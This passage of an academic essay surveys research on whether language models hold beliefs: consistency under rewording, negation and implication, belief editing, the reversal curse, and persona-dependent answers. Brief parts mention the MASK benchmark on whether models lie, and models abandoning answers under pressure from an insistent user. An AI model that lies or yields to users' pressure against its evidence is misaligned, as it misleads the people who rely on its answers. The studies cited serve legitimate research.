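Coins are a special case, because the model has no information about them except what the prompt supplies. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, studied claims that contradict what a model learned in training, such as that London is the capital of France. They phrased 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, then asked models whether the true answer was correct and whether the false answer was correct. A model counted as following the prompt only if it rejected the true answer (Paris) and accepted the false one (London). They left out facts that a model got wrong without the false claim.

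Wording affected how often the 16 models with enough usable answers followed the prompt. They were more likely than average to follow commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority and sentences addressed to a child. They were less likely to follow rhetorical questions, claims containing "might" and reports of what somebody's brother believes. Larger models and those with post-training generally followed the prompt less. Some of this is what one would expect of a believer, who should trust a reference book more than a brother's opinion, but addressing a claim to a child is not evidence that it is true.

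*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is another departure from sensible revision, since a sensible reader would more readily accept a correction about who is prime minister than about the boiling point of water.

A prompt can also change an answer by selecting between two stored facts. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied cases where a model had learned both an outdated fact and its replacement but gave the outdated one. When the prompt began with a date, the model gave the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. The date contains no information about the fact, so the model did not learn the new answer from the prompt.

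*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that a single direction in a model's internal vectors controls whether the model answers from the prompt or from its stored knowledge. Moving the vectors along this direction had the same effect across different subjects and kinds of task. This suggests that models have something like a general readiness to rely on the prompt. The result does not rule out that models also judge each claim on its merits, as a careful believer would.

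### Accepting a claim and supposing it

Du and colleagues also included sentences such as "Suppose London is the capital of France", and the models followed these more than average. Plain assertions did not differ significantly from the average. A person who goes along with a supposition has not changed their mind, and under that supposition "yes" is the right answer to "Is London the capital of France?" The test therefore can't distinguish a model that has accepted the claim from one that is only answering as if it were true.

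To test whether a model has accepted the claim that London is the capital of France or only supposed it, an experimenter could introduce the claim, let the model use it for a while, and then ask in the same text where a traveller should really go to visit the French parliament. The model should answer Paris if it had only supposed the claim and London if it had accepted it. Asking about the claim's consequences before the supposition ends would not separate the two cases, because someone who merely supposes that London is the capital will also infer that the parliament meets there. The answer should not depend on a particular phrase such as "in reality", since a model could learn that such phrases usually introduce the textbook answer.

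Contrary evidence provides another test. A surprising run of tosses should weaken someone's belief that a coin is fair, but it gives them no reason to stop assuming it is fair in an exercise that tells them to. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison. They told models in some prompts that a source had reported a probability of heads, and in others told the same models to assume one. When asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, no model revised the assumed probability after seeing 16 new tosses, while five of the six studied most closely revised the reported one, as one would expect if the models treated the two differently. But when asked only about the next toss, four of the models revised the assumed probability too, so the distinction was not stable.

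How long a change lasts is a less useful test, because GPT-3 lost whatever it took from a prompt when the text left its context window, whether it had accepted the claim or only supposed it. If the believer is the instance, its beliefs can change within a conversation, and giving way to an insistent user may be one way this happens. If the believer is the model with its fixed parameters, only further training or direct editing of the parameters can change its beliefs. Some newer assistants save notes from one conversation and put them in the next prompt, so a claim can outlast the text in which it first appeared. But a note that records only the claim leaves out whether the user asserted it or asked the assistant to imagine it.

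## What consistent answers could show, and what the tests found

Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France names Paris however the question is worded, denies that the capital is Lyon, and expects to find the French parliament in Paris. One correct answer from GPT-3 does not show whether it would do all this. Researchers have therefore asked language models sets of logically connected questions and checked whether the answers are consistent.

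### Three kinds of consistency

A model is consistent under rewording if it gives the same answer to questions with the same meaning. It is consistent under negation if it rejects the negation of any statement it accepts, so it does not answer "yes" to both "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is it false that Paris is the capital of France?" It is consistent under implication if it accepts what follows from the statements it accepts. This includes the contrapositive, so a model that accepts that all birds have wings but denies that an animal has wings should also deny that the animal is a bird.

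The usual measure for rewording comes from Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They compare the wordings two at a time. With $n$ wordings there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the score is the share of pairs in which the two answers agree:

$$c = \frac{\text{pairs with the same answer}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to three wordings of a question and "Lyon" to a fourth. Of the six possible pairs of answers, the three without "Lyon" agree and the three with it do not, so the score is 50%, even though three quarters of the answers are the same. A program that ignored the question and drew "Paris" with probability 0.7 and "Lyon" with probability 0.3 each time would have no settled answer, but its answers would still agree in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of pairs on average.

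For implication, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, start from a list of rules such as "if X is a bird, X has wings". A rule applies when the model accepts its condition, and the model breaks the rule if it then fails to accept the conclusion:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{rules broken}}{\text{rules that apply}}$$

If a model answers that a swallow is a bird, has wings, is not a fish and does not lay eggs, it breaks one of the three rules about birds and scores 67%. Rules about fish don't count, because the model answered that a swallow is not a fish.

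None of these measures depends on the answers being true. Elazar and colleagues tested a simple program that always gives the most common answer for a type of question, so it would name the same city as everyone's birthplace. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Accurate answers are also consistent, because true statements don't contradict each other. A model that had learned a thousand facts separately would therefore pass every consistency test on those facts. Consistent mistakes are better evidence that a model connects its answers. If a model wrongly classified whales as fish and also answered that they have gills, it would be drawing a conclusion it could not have copied from a biology book.

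### How much consistency is worth as evidence

Suppose that a model answers "Paris" in all of twenty wordings. How far this supports the view that it has a belief depends on how likely the same result would be if it had none. Bayes' rule expresses this as a relation between odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{belief} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{no belief} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{belief})}{P(\text{no belief})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{belief})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no belief})}$$

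The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. As an invented example, a believer might answer "Paris" all twenty times with probability 0.95. A program that only matched the frequencies of its training text might do the same with probability 0.90, because atlases, school books and travel sites name Paris in all of those wordings. The ratio is then 1.06, so someone who started with a probability of 0.50 that the model has the belief should raise it to 0.51.

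A question that no author has ever answered is a much better test of belief. Suppose researchers add a made-up fact to the training text, that the capital of Velmora is Tarsk, and then ask the model where the French ambassador to Velmora probably lives. If a model with beliefs would answer "Tarsk" with probability 0.80 and a model that only matched its text would do so with probability 0.05, the correct answer is 16 times as likely from the model with beliefs. Starting from 0.50, a correct answer would raise the probability that the model has beliefs to 0.94, and a wrong answer would lower it to 0.17.

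A sceptic can argue that the chance of success without belief is higher than 0.05, which would shrink the ratio. GPT-3 extends patterns in text to new sentences, and "ambassadors live in capitals" is one such pattern. But the more new questions GPT-3 can answer this way, the more closely it meets the conditions that dispositionalists set for belief. The sceptic then has to say what is still missing, and can do so only if belief requires more than the right behaviour, such as an internal representation or conscious experience.

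For a dispositionalist, giving consistent answers is part of having a belief, rather than evidence of a hidden state. The likelihood ratio still matters, because an experimenter can ask only a few of the possible questions and has to infer how the model would answer the rest. Answers to twenty nearly identical wordings of one question are weak evidence for that inference.

An obvious objection is that belief can't require perfect consistency, since people contradict themselves about politics and money, and pollsters get different results when they reword a question. Elazar and colleagues answer that people rarely make the mistake they test for, which is contradicting themselves on a simple factual question when its wording changes. They offer no measurements of people, but this seems right for questions such as where a television series was first shown.

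How people respond after contradicting themselves is a better basis for comparison. Someone who says a shop is closed on Mondays and then suggests going there on Monday will usually see the problem once a friend points it out, and will take back one of the two statements. GPT-3 kept nothing from one prompt to the next, and it scored poorly at comparing sentences, so it would probably have often missed a conflict even within one text.

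### Rewording the question

Most of the early tests used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, related models that fill in hidden words, rather than GPT-3. The versions tested had fewer than 400 million parameters.

Elazar and colleagues built on Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank sentences. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, for example "*Seinfeld* originally aired on ___" and "*Seinfeld* premiered on ___". They measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer. The models had to choose from a list of suitable answers, such as television networks, which made the task easier.

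| Percentages | Accurate | Consistent | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT, large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa, large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT, largest version | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |
| RoBERTa trained on 100 million tokens | 22.1 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
| Small RoBERTa trained on 1 million tokens | 11.2 | 37.1 | 2.8 |

The last two rows compare real models, and the one with less training was more consistent but less accurate. Usually accuracy and consistency rose together. BERT's consistency was 92% on capitals and 44% on who owns what. It was 65.2% on facts that BERT got right in at least one wording, and 48.1% on the rest.

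When prompted for the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT correctly filled in the blank with Amsterdam after "was born in", but with Madagascar after "is native to" and Luxembourg before "-born person". These answers show little sign of any belief about Pauw. BERT also attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues list. This could reflect a false belief or a strong association between Microsoft and software, and rewording the prompt is not enough on its own to tell which.

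Researchers can also train a model to be consistent. Elazar and colleagues trained a smaller version of BERT to make similar predictions for every wording of three relations. On 25 other relations, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and its accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the ordinary word-prediction part of this training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%. The model had become somewhat more like the program that gives everyone the same birthplace. Anyone using a consistency score as evidence of belief therefore needs to know whether the model's developers trained it to be consistent.

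Hase and colleagues used the same pairwise measure on versions of RoBERTa and BART with about 100 million parameters, which they had first trained to answer questions or judge factual claims. On questions such as which team a certain basketball player plays for, 69.5% of reworded pairs got the same answer. On a second set, built from a database and worded less naturally, only 25.8% did. Consistency was higher when the first answer was right (91.8% on the first set and 37.2% on the second) than when it was wrong (61.4% and 24.6%). We would expect much of this pattern from a person who knows some of the answers and guesses the rest.

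*Reliability Check* (Khatun and Brown, 2023) tested a closer relative of GPT-3, text-davinci-003. Although the paper's title refers to GPT-3, this model belongs to OpenAI's later GPT-3.5 series and had been through post-training. Khatun and Brown presented it with 1,268 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, stereotypes and popular misconceptions, and asked about each one in four ways. One prompt asked "Is this true?" and another asked "Is this true in the real world?" A third addressed the model as a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge, and the last began "I think" and asked whether the user was right.

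Khatun and Brown report that 6.2% of answers differed from the answer to "Is this true?", but their counts by category add up to 332 out of 3,804 comparisons, or 8.7%. By those counts, answers changed in 5.6% of comparisons for facts, 15.8% for misconceptions and 18.6% for fiction. Some of the changes were reasonable, because "The Hobbits live in Middle Earth" is true of the novels and false of the real world, so "Is this true?" and a question about the real world can have different answers.

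Under the likelihood argument, a program that follows its text should produce the low figure for facts and the high one for misconceptions, because web pages agree more about facts than about misconceptions. But people also waver more on disputed subjects, so the pattern is only weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Negation

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-gap sentences and compared each model's first choice with and without it. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On the largest group, about 20,000 facts, the larger BERT gave the same first answer to both versions 45.0% of the time. The figure was 46.6% for Transformer-XL, which like GPT-3 predicts each word only from the words before it, and 89.4% for ELMo, an older model.

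A model can complete a sentence without accepting it, so these apparent contradictions may not reflect contradictory beliefs. People usually write that something is not the case when a reader might have expected it to be, as in "penguins cannot fly", so "fly" is a sensible guess for the word after "cannot". The models also could not decline to answer. In a few cases, their choices did suit the negative sentence. After "The capital of X is not", some models proposed words such as "listed" and "known", which are more likely there than the name of a city.

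A second experiment avoids this difficulty, because Kassner and Schütze wrote all the training text themselves. It described 200 invented subjects with 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad", and contained as many negative sentences as positive ones. For 70% of the subjects the text included both kinds, so a model could learn that whatever is good is not bad. For the others it included only one kind, and the model had to work out the missing sentences. BERT, trained from scratch on this text, was right about 90% of the time on sentences it had seen and 20% of the time on the missing ones. After further training to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. So a model of this design could handle negation, but learning to predict hidden words had not taught it to. This is stronger evidence against belief than the sentences about birds,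 because the answers were new combinations that followed from what the model had learned. However, the experiment used a tiny language and did not test GPT-3.

Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT had completed correctly. BERT completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk", whereas a person asked about birds would ignore the stray word. When the misleading word came from BERT's runner-up answers, accuracy on the largest group of facts dropped from 100% to about 40%. Random words lowered it by 22 points.

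Khatun and Brown also found that text-davinci-003 had trouble with negation, but one of their examples shows how easily a test can mistake agreement for disagreement. Given "Good luck charms don't work", the model replied "No, I do not believe that good luck charms work". A program that recorded only the first word would count this as disagreement, although the model was agreeing, as people often do when they answer a negative statement with "no". In another example, the model's answers did conflict. For "The Earth is the only known planet to support life", it gave "no" a probability above 99% in all four wordings when it had to answer in one word, but when it could answer at length, it wrote that the statement was true in three of the four. An experimenter who wants to say what the model believed about the Earth would have to explain why one form of answer counts and the other does not.

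### Following an implication in both directions

Hase and colleagues tested implication with pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When the model was right about the first statement, it was right about the second 85.6% of the time. They also tested the contrapositive. When the model's answer to the second statement implied that the first was false, it rejected the first only 16.5% of the time. For example, a model that rejected "A viper has a brain" would usually still accept "A viper is a vertebrate".

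A program that made no connection between the statements could produce both scores, even though they look contradictory. If all the statements were true, a program that judged each one separately might accept 90% of the first statements and 85% of the second. It would then accept the second statement in 85% of the cases where it accepted the first, which looks like good reasoning, but reject the first in only 10% of the cases where it rejected the second. The real scores resemble this pattern. They don't prove that the model made no connections, but a forward score of 85.6% is evidence that it did only if its answers to the second statements would have been worse on their own.

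Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, gave a similar test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and models from Anthropic and the French company Mistral. They asked sets of three separate questions, for example whether a bird has a wing, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether a blackbird has a wing. If a model accepted the first two statements, they checked whether it accepted the third. They had to discard 593 of the 1,289 sets because of errors, such as labelling "A flower is a plant" as never true. Larger models did only somewhat better, and Claude-instant-1.2, a small and cheap model, was the most coherent.

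Across the models, accuracy correlated with this forward coherence at 0.83, as one would expect if coherence came largely from getting each statement right. Accuracy correlated with contrapositive coherence at only 0.41, so the backward test measures something that accuracy doesn't capture, although some of the difference may be noise. Ward and colleagues conclude that models can show consistent beliefs, in a behavioural sense and on the questions tested. They add that question-answering gives only limited evidence about belief, and that the consistency might not extend to other settings.

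### Changing one answer and checking the rest

Hase and colleagues also adjusted a model's parameters until it changed its answer about one statement, and then checked which other answers had changed. If the model now answers that a viper is a vertebrate, it should also answer that a viper has a brain, but its answers about whether vipers are venomous or whether Chile is a country should stay the same.

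Changing the chosen answer was easy, and it worked almost every time on true-or-false statements. After a single edit, the models gave the right answer to the connected statement, which followed from the first, 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the method. With the best method, the figure was 58.3% before the edit, when the model still rejected the first statement. The rise of 17 points is some of the better evidence in the paper that the answers were connected, because the experimenters changed only one of them directly. After ten edits in a row, the figure was between 49% and 61%.

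The edits also changed answers that did not logically depend on the new fact, especially answers about the same subject. In the database questions, for example, the award a person has won implies nothing about where that person studied. Even with the least damaging method, only 48% of answers to such unrelated questions about the same person stayed the same after an edit, compared with 64% of answers to questions in general.

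Hase and colleagues drew what they call belief graphs, in which each statement is a point and an arrow runs from one statement to another if changing the model's answer to the first changes its answer to the second. One graph contained 10,444 statements. For one statement in twenty, a single edit changed the answers to more than 390 others, and they could see no reason for most of the arrows. In a logically consistent model, if changing A changes B, and changing B changes C, then changing A should always change C. This held 67% of the time in one graph and 24% in another.

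Hase and colleagues conclude that their models had the qualities of a believer only to a limited extent. But the editing results call for some caution, because an edit forces one output to change by altering numbers on which thousands of other outputs also depend, rather than by giving the model evidence that vipers are vertebrates. If a surgeon could do the same to a person, the person's other beliefs might end up just as disordered, but that wouldn't show that the person had no beliefs before the surgery.

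### Repairing contradictions from outside

Kassner and colleagues, who did not expect a language model to be consistent on its own, built a larger system around one and asked whether that system could have beliefs. The model was Macaw, a version of Google's T5 trained on about 400,000 questions and answers. It judged 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, such as "a swallow has gills." It accepted about 98% of the true statements but also many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom." Only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

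The system stored every answer in a memory, the "BeliefBank", along with the model's confidence in it. A program called a constraint solver then compared the stored answers with 2,612 rules the researchers collected, and changed answers to keep the total penalty as low as possible. Changing an answer added a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule added one equal to the rule's weight.

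Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its confidence was 0.9 in the first answer and 0.7 in the second, and that the rule against being both has a weight of 1. Keeping both answers breaks that rule, for a penalty of 1. Changing the "plant" answer has a penalty of 0.9, and also breaks the rule that trees are plants, since Macaw answered that a pine is a tree. Changing the "vertebrate" answer has a penalty of 0.7, the lowest of the three, so the solver changes that one.

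The researchers also tried reminding the model of its own earlier answers before each new question.

| After all the questions | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| With reminders about the same animal or plant, chosen at random | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| With reminders relevant to the question | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| With relevant reminders and the solver | 86.6% | 97.0% |

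(F1 combines the share of true statements that the model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true.)

The solver's results are evidence about the combined system, not about Macaw alone. People supplied the rules and a separate program applied them. Macaw's parameters never changed, so Macaw itself did not become more consistent. In some cases, the solver made the answers consistent by replacing a true one with a false one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but its other stored answers included that rats have tails and catch mice, and the solver changed the correct answer to fit them.

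The reminders reveal more about the model itself. Asked whether a swallow has gills, Macaw answered yes. Asked again after the sentence "Swallows are not fish", which it had also produced, it answered no. Macaw could use the connection between fish and gills, but it applied the fact that swallows are not fish only when that fact was in the prompt. On a representational account, a belief should be available whenever it is relevant. A system that stores its answers and looks them up before replying comes closer to meeting that condition than Macaw does alone, and the account does not require the store to be inside the language model.

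### Learning a fact in one direction

The experiment most directly relevant to GPT-3 is in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers further trained the 2020 base model on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked the model about the facts in new wordings and in both directions.

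| Order of the fact in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters could identify Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time", but could not name her when asked who directed it. Guessing at random among the 30 names would have been right 3.3% of the time. Berglund and colleagues also checked whether the description made the correct name more probable, even if GPT-3 did not output it. GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the list. They tried other model sizes, more data, a question-and-answer format and extra examples of facts in both orders, but none of these helped.

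This test suits the likelihood argument because the facts were invented, so no web page could have supplied the reversed sentence, and anyone who believes that Barrington directed the film should be able to produce it easily. GPT-3's complete failure is strong evidence against the idea that further training had stored a belief about her in its parameters, rather than a tendency to continue her name in a certain way. On the representational account, GPT-3 could not use whatever the training had stored to make a simple inference.

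The same model, the largest GPT-3, reversed every fact correctly when the prompt contained the fact and three worked examples. It could therefore draw the inference from text in its prompt, but not from its parameters. Someone who thinks the believer is the instance can accept both results and still say that the instance has a belief about Barrington.

People also find it harder to recall things in reverse order. Most recite the alphabet more slowly from Z to A, and psychologists have found similar effects with other memorised lists. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no effect in people as stark as this one. Someone who had forgotten the director's name would usually recognise it on a list, but GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

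The result is clearest for facts added by further training. In the original training text, common facts appear in both orders, which would hide the problem. Berglund and colleagues looked for it there by asking GPT-4 about film stars and their parents. It named a parent for 79% of the stars, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for a child of each parent, it named the star in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to give out information about private individuals. However, base models from Meta's Llama family, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

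*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. Training models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, worked much better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. The failure therefore comes from how GPT-3 and many other models are trained, and is not a limit on language models in general.

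### Larger and newer models

The models in most of these tests were small, and consistency generally improves with scale. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens. Both accuracy and consistency under rewording rose with each increase in training text.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, extended this to large assistants. They wanted to test whether models lie, which means saying what one does not believe, so they first had to establish what each model believed. They asked about a fact three times in a neutral way and, where the answer was yes or no, added two indirect questions about related details. They counted the answer as the model's belief if all the answers agreed, and otherwise recorded "no belief". Larger models gave consistent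 answers more often, which Ren and colleagues take as support for the idea that it makes sense to study beliefs in language models.

The trend is real progress over BERT, which gave three birthplaces for Adriaan Pauw, but it partly reflects greater accuracy. A model that gets more facts right will contradict itself less, whether or not it connects those facts, and in the same study accuracy rose steeply with training compute, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models. Asking the same question three times mainly tests whether random token selection changes the answer. The two indirect questions are more informative. Consistent mistakes would be more informative still, but the pass rate combines right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether consistent mistakes have become more common.

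Three papers from 2026 use broader or more graded measures than earlier work. *Illusions of Confidence?* uses consistency across a group of related questions to assess whether a model is truthful, and *Is This Your Final Answer?* proposes consistency across contexts as a measure of how far to trust an answer. Both improve on repeating one question, since a whole set of related answers is less likely to have appeared together in the model's training text. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* treats stability as a matter of degree. This suits accounts such as Schwitzgebel's better than a yes-or-no label does, because on those accounts a model can meet the conditions for belief more or less fully.

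Even a perfect consistency score would not measure how firmly a model holds its answer. Li and colleagues measured this with coin tosses. Two models could both answer "Paris" to a hundred wordings of a question, but one might switch to "Lyon" after one sentence from a confident user.

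## Answers that change with the speaker or the conversation

A language model's answers also depend on who is supposed to be speaking. In her July 2020 contribution to Zimmermann and colleagues, Amanda Askell wrote that GPT-3 "lacks a coherent identity or belief state across contexts". It continues as whichever speaker the prompt introduces, so it writes favourably about science as Sarah, who likes science, and unfavourably as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. Askell's explanation was that many different people had written the training text, which is also the idea behind the mixture formula.

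### GPT-3 as a chameleon

In the same symposium, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, because it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that could drive many of them. He suggested that perhaps people should ask whether those agents are conscious, rather than whether the engine is. The same could apply to belief, in which case Sarah and Bob would be the candidates for having beliefs in Askell's example.

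*Regarding GPT-3's faculties* (2020), a post on the blog Machinamenta, listed belief first among the things GPT-3 lacked. Its reason was that GPT-3 gave wildly different answers depending on the prompt and made things up with no sign that it was doing so. The post added that GPT-3 has no record of where its information came from. People often remember their sources, so someone who hears that a newspaper has withdrawn a story can stop believing what they read in it. The post allowed that GPT-3 contained knowledge, but only in the sense that Wikipedia does.

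The example of Sarah and Bob is weaker evidence against GPT-3 having beliefs than it seems. An actor playing Bob also disparages science but still has views about it, which we can learn by talking to the actor after the show. It's hard to know what would count as talking to a base model out of character, because every prompt suggests some kind of speaker, including a prompt that asks for the model's own opinion. So we can learn little from either Sarah's or Bob's lines about what GPT-3 believes, if it believes anything.

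Kevin Lacker (2020), in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, asked GPT-3 absurd questions to see whether it would notice. It answered that a foot has two eyes, that the sun has one, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered yes. He had used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which contained five sensible questions with confident, correct answers. He warned that a different prompt could change GPT-3's behaviour drastically.

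Nick Cammarata of OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could identify nonsense questions. In his view, GPT-3 wrote what the AI in the text would say, whether or not it was right. He added a description of a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tried a longer version of this prompt on 51 questions. GPT-3 flagged 14 of the 15 nonsensical ones and treated 29 of the 36 sensible ones as sensible. Five of its seven mistakes on sensible questions were about things nobody could know, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

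The new prompt did not remove the old answers. When Cammarata's version of the prompt ended with the question of how many bonks are in a quoit, the first token of the flag had a probability of 36%. The second most likely token, at 17.5%, led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks. GPT-3 also flagged "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", apparently because an example of nonsense in the prompt had mentioned Hawaii and rainbows. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that prompts of this kind separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. That would explain why GPT-3 flagged a question about a pencil's kidneys and answered one about a cow's.

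Lacker's results therefore show what GPT-3 wrote as a speaker who always answers, not that it believed feet have eyes. Cammarata's prompt produced a more sceptical speaker, but that scepticism also depended on the examples.

### Imitating survey respondents

The forum post by skybrian suggested that GPT-3's apparent beliefs might vary with the author it imitates. Argyle, Busby and colleagues in effect tested this in *Out of One, Many* (2022), using the backgrounds of thousands of participants in American surveys.

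For each person, they wrote a short first-person description with details such as race, gender, age, political ideology, party and church attendance. It ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for". They then compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the Republican and Democratic candidates, and counted the more probable one as its answer. The table shows how often this matched the vote the real person had reported.

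| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong supporters of a party | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak supporters of a party | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Much of the high overall agreement was easy to achieve, because the description named the person's party. A program that always picked that party's candidate would also be right about nearly all strong supporters. GPT-3 did only a little better than a coin toss on independents, though Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. The 2020 result is more impressive than it looks, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the election.

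In another experiment, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 list four words describing Democrats or Republicans, again in the role of a particular respondent. They mixed its lists with lists by real people and showed them to 2,873 judges. The judges thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human ones. They correctly guessed the supposed writer's political leaning for 52.8% of GPT-3's lists and 60.1% of the human lists. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time. The political views of GPT-3's characters were therefore recognisable, though less so than those of the people they imitated.

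In a third experiment, the prompt contained a person's answers to eleven survey questions, and GPT-3 supplied the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The associations in GPT-3's answers differed from those in the human answers by 0.026 on average, although overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in this figure.

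These results support Askell's observation. GPT-3 could produce many sets of political attitudes rather than just one, and each new answer tended to fit what the prompt said about the speaker. Someone who identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions could take this as a reason to attribute beliefs to the character. But Argyle and colleagues claim only that GPT-3 reproduces the attitudes of groups, not that it can simulate a particular individual. If GPT-3 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.6 after some description, the character will have voted for him in about six out of ten runs. That may be a good estimate of how people who fit the description vote, but each of those people would know whom they voted for.

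The characters also have much in common, because the same parameters produce all of them. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 later models on a task in which people name words that begin with a given letter. Many models gave a plausible number of words on average, but none varied as much as people do, even when the researchers pooled several models. A prompt can give a character a political party and a church, but the character's vocabulary and most of its facts come from the shared parameters.

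### Whose beliefs they would be

If language models have beliefs, those beliefs could belong to the parameters, to the character, or to the instance, meaning the model together with one text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that they belong to the character. He writes that a model trained on text by people who disagree should not be expected to have its own belief on the disputed points, so Hase and colleagues were wrong to look for beliefs in the model as a whole.

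Andreas's main illustration is an encyclopedia with three types of authors. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author, while only an O author could have written the remaining 36%. The network's articles contradicted one another, but most kept to one set of statements.

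The network did so by keeping track of the author's type. Suppose the two sets of statements are equally large and do not overlap. After one statement from set A, the author cannot be type B, and type A is twice as likely as type O, because an O author had only a 1/2 chance of choosing from set A. After five statements from set A, the odds of type A over type O are 32 to 1. A perfect reader of five statements would be wrong only when an O author took all five from the same set, which happens in 1/3 × 2/32, or about 2%, of the articles. Andreas found that a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity at the fifth position with 98% accuracy, which is as good as any reader could do on these assumptions. When he set the network's starting activity to the average for A authors, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

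The experiment gives a clear sense in which a character can have views that the model lacks. When the network starts an article with no preceding text, it draws the first statement at random, and that statement begins to determine which author it will imitate. The imitated author's beliefs therefore depend on a random draw rather than on evidence, which is what a person's beliefs are supposed to depend on.

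Andreas thinks something similar happens in real models, and cites GPT-3's results on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of its answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the questions. But the truthful answers given with the professor prompt were often uninformative, and prompting a model to write as a careful character cannot supply facts that are missing from its parameters.

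Characters can also be incoherent within a single text. A later version of GPT-3 continued a story whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. Two sentences later, the narrator said their mother had always made it for them as a child. Andreas calls this a failure to model an author with coherent beliefs, and he claims only that models sometimes succeed. When they do, he says, they have beliefs in the same sense as a robot's planning software does.

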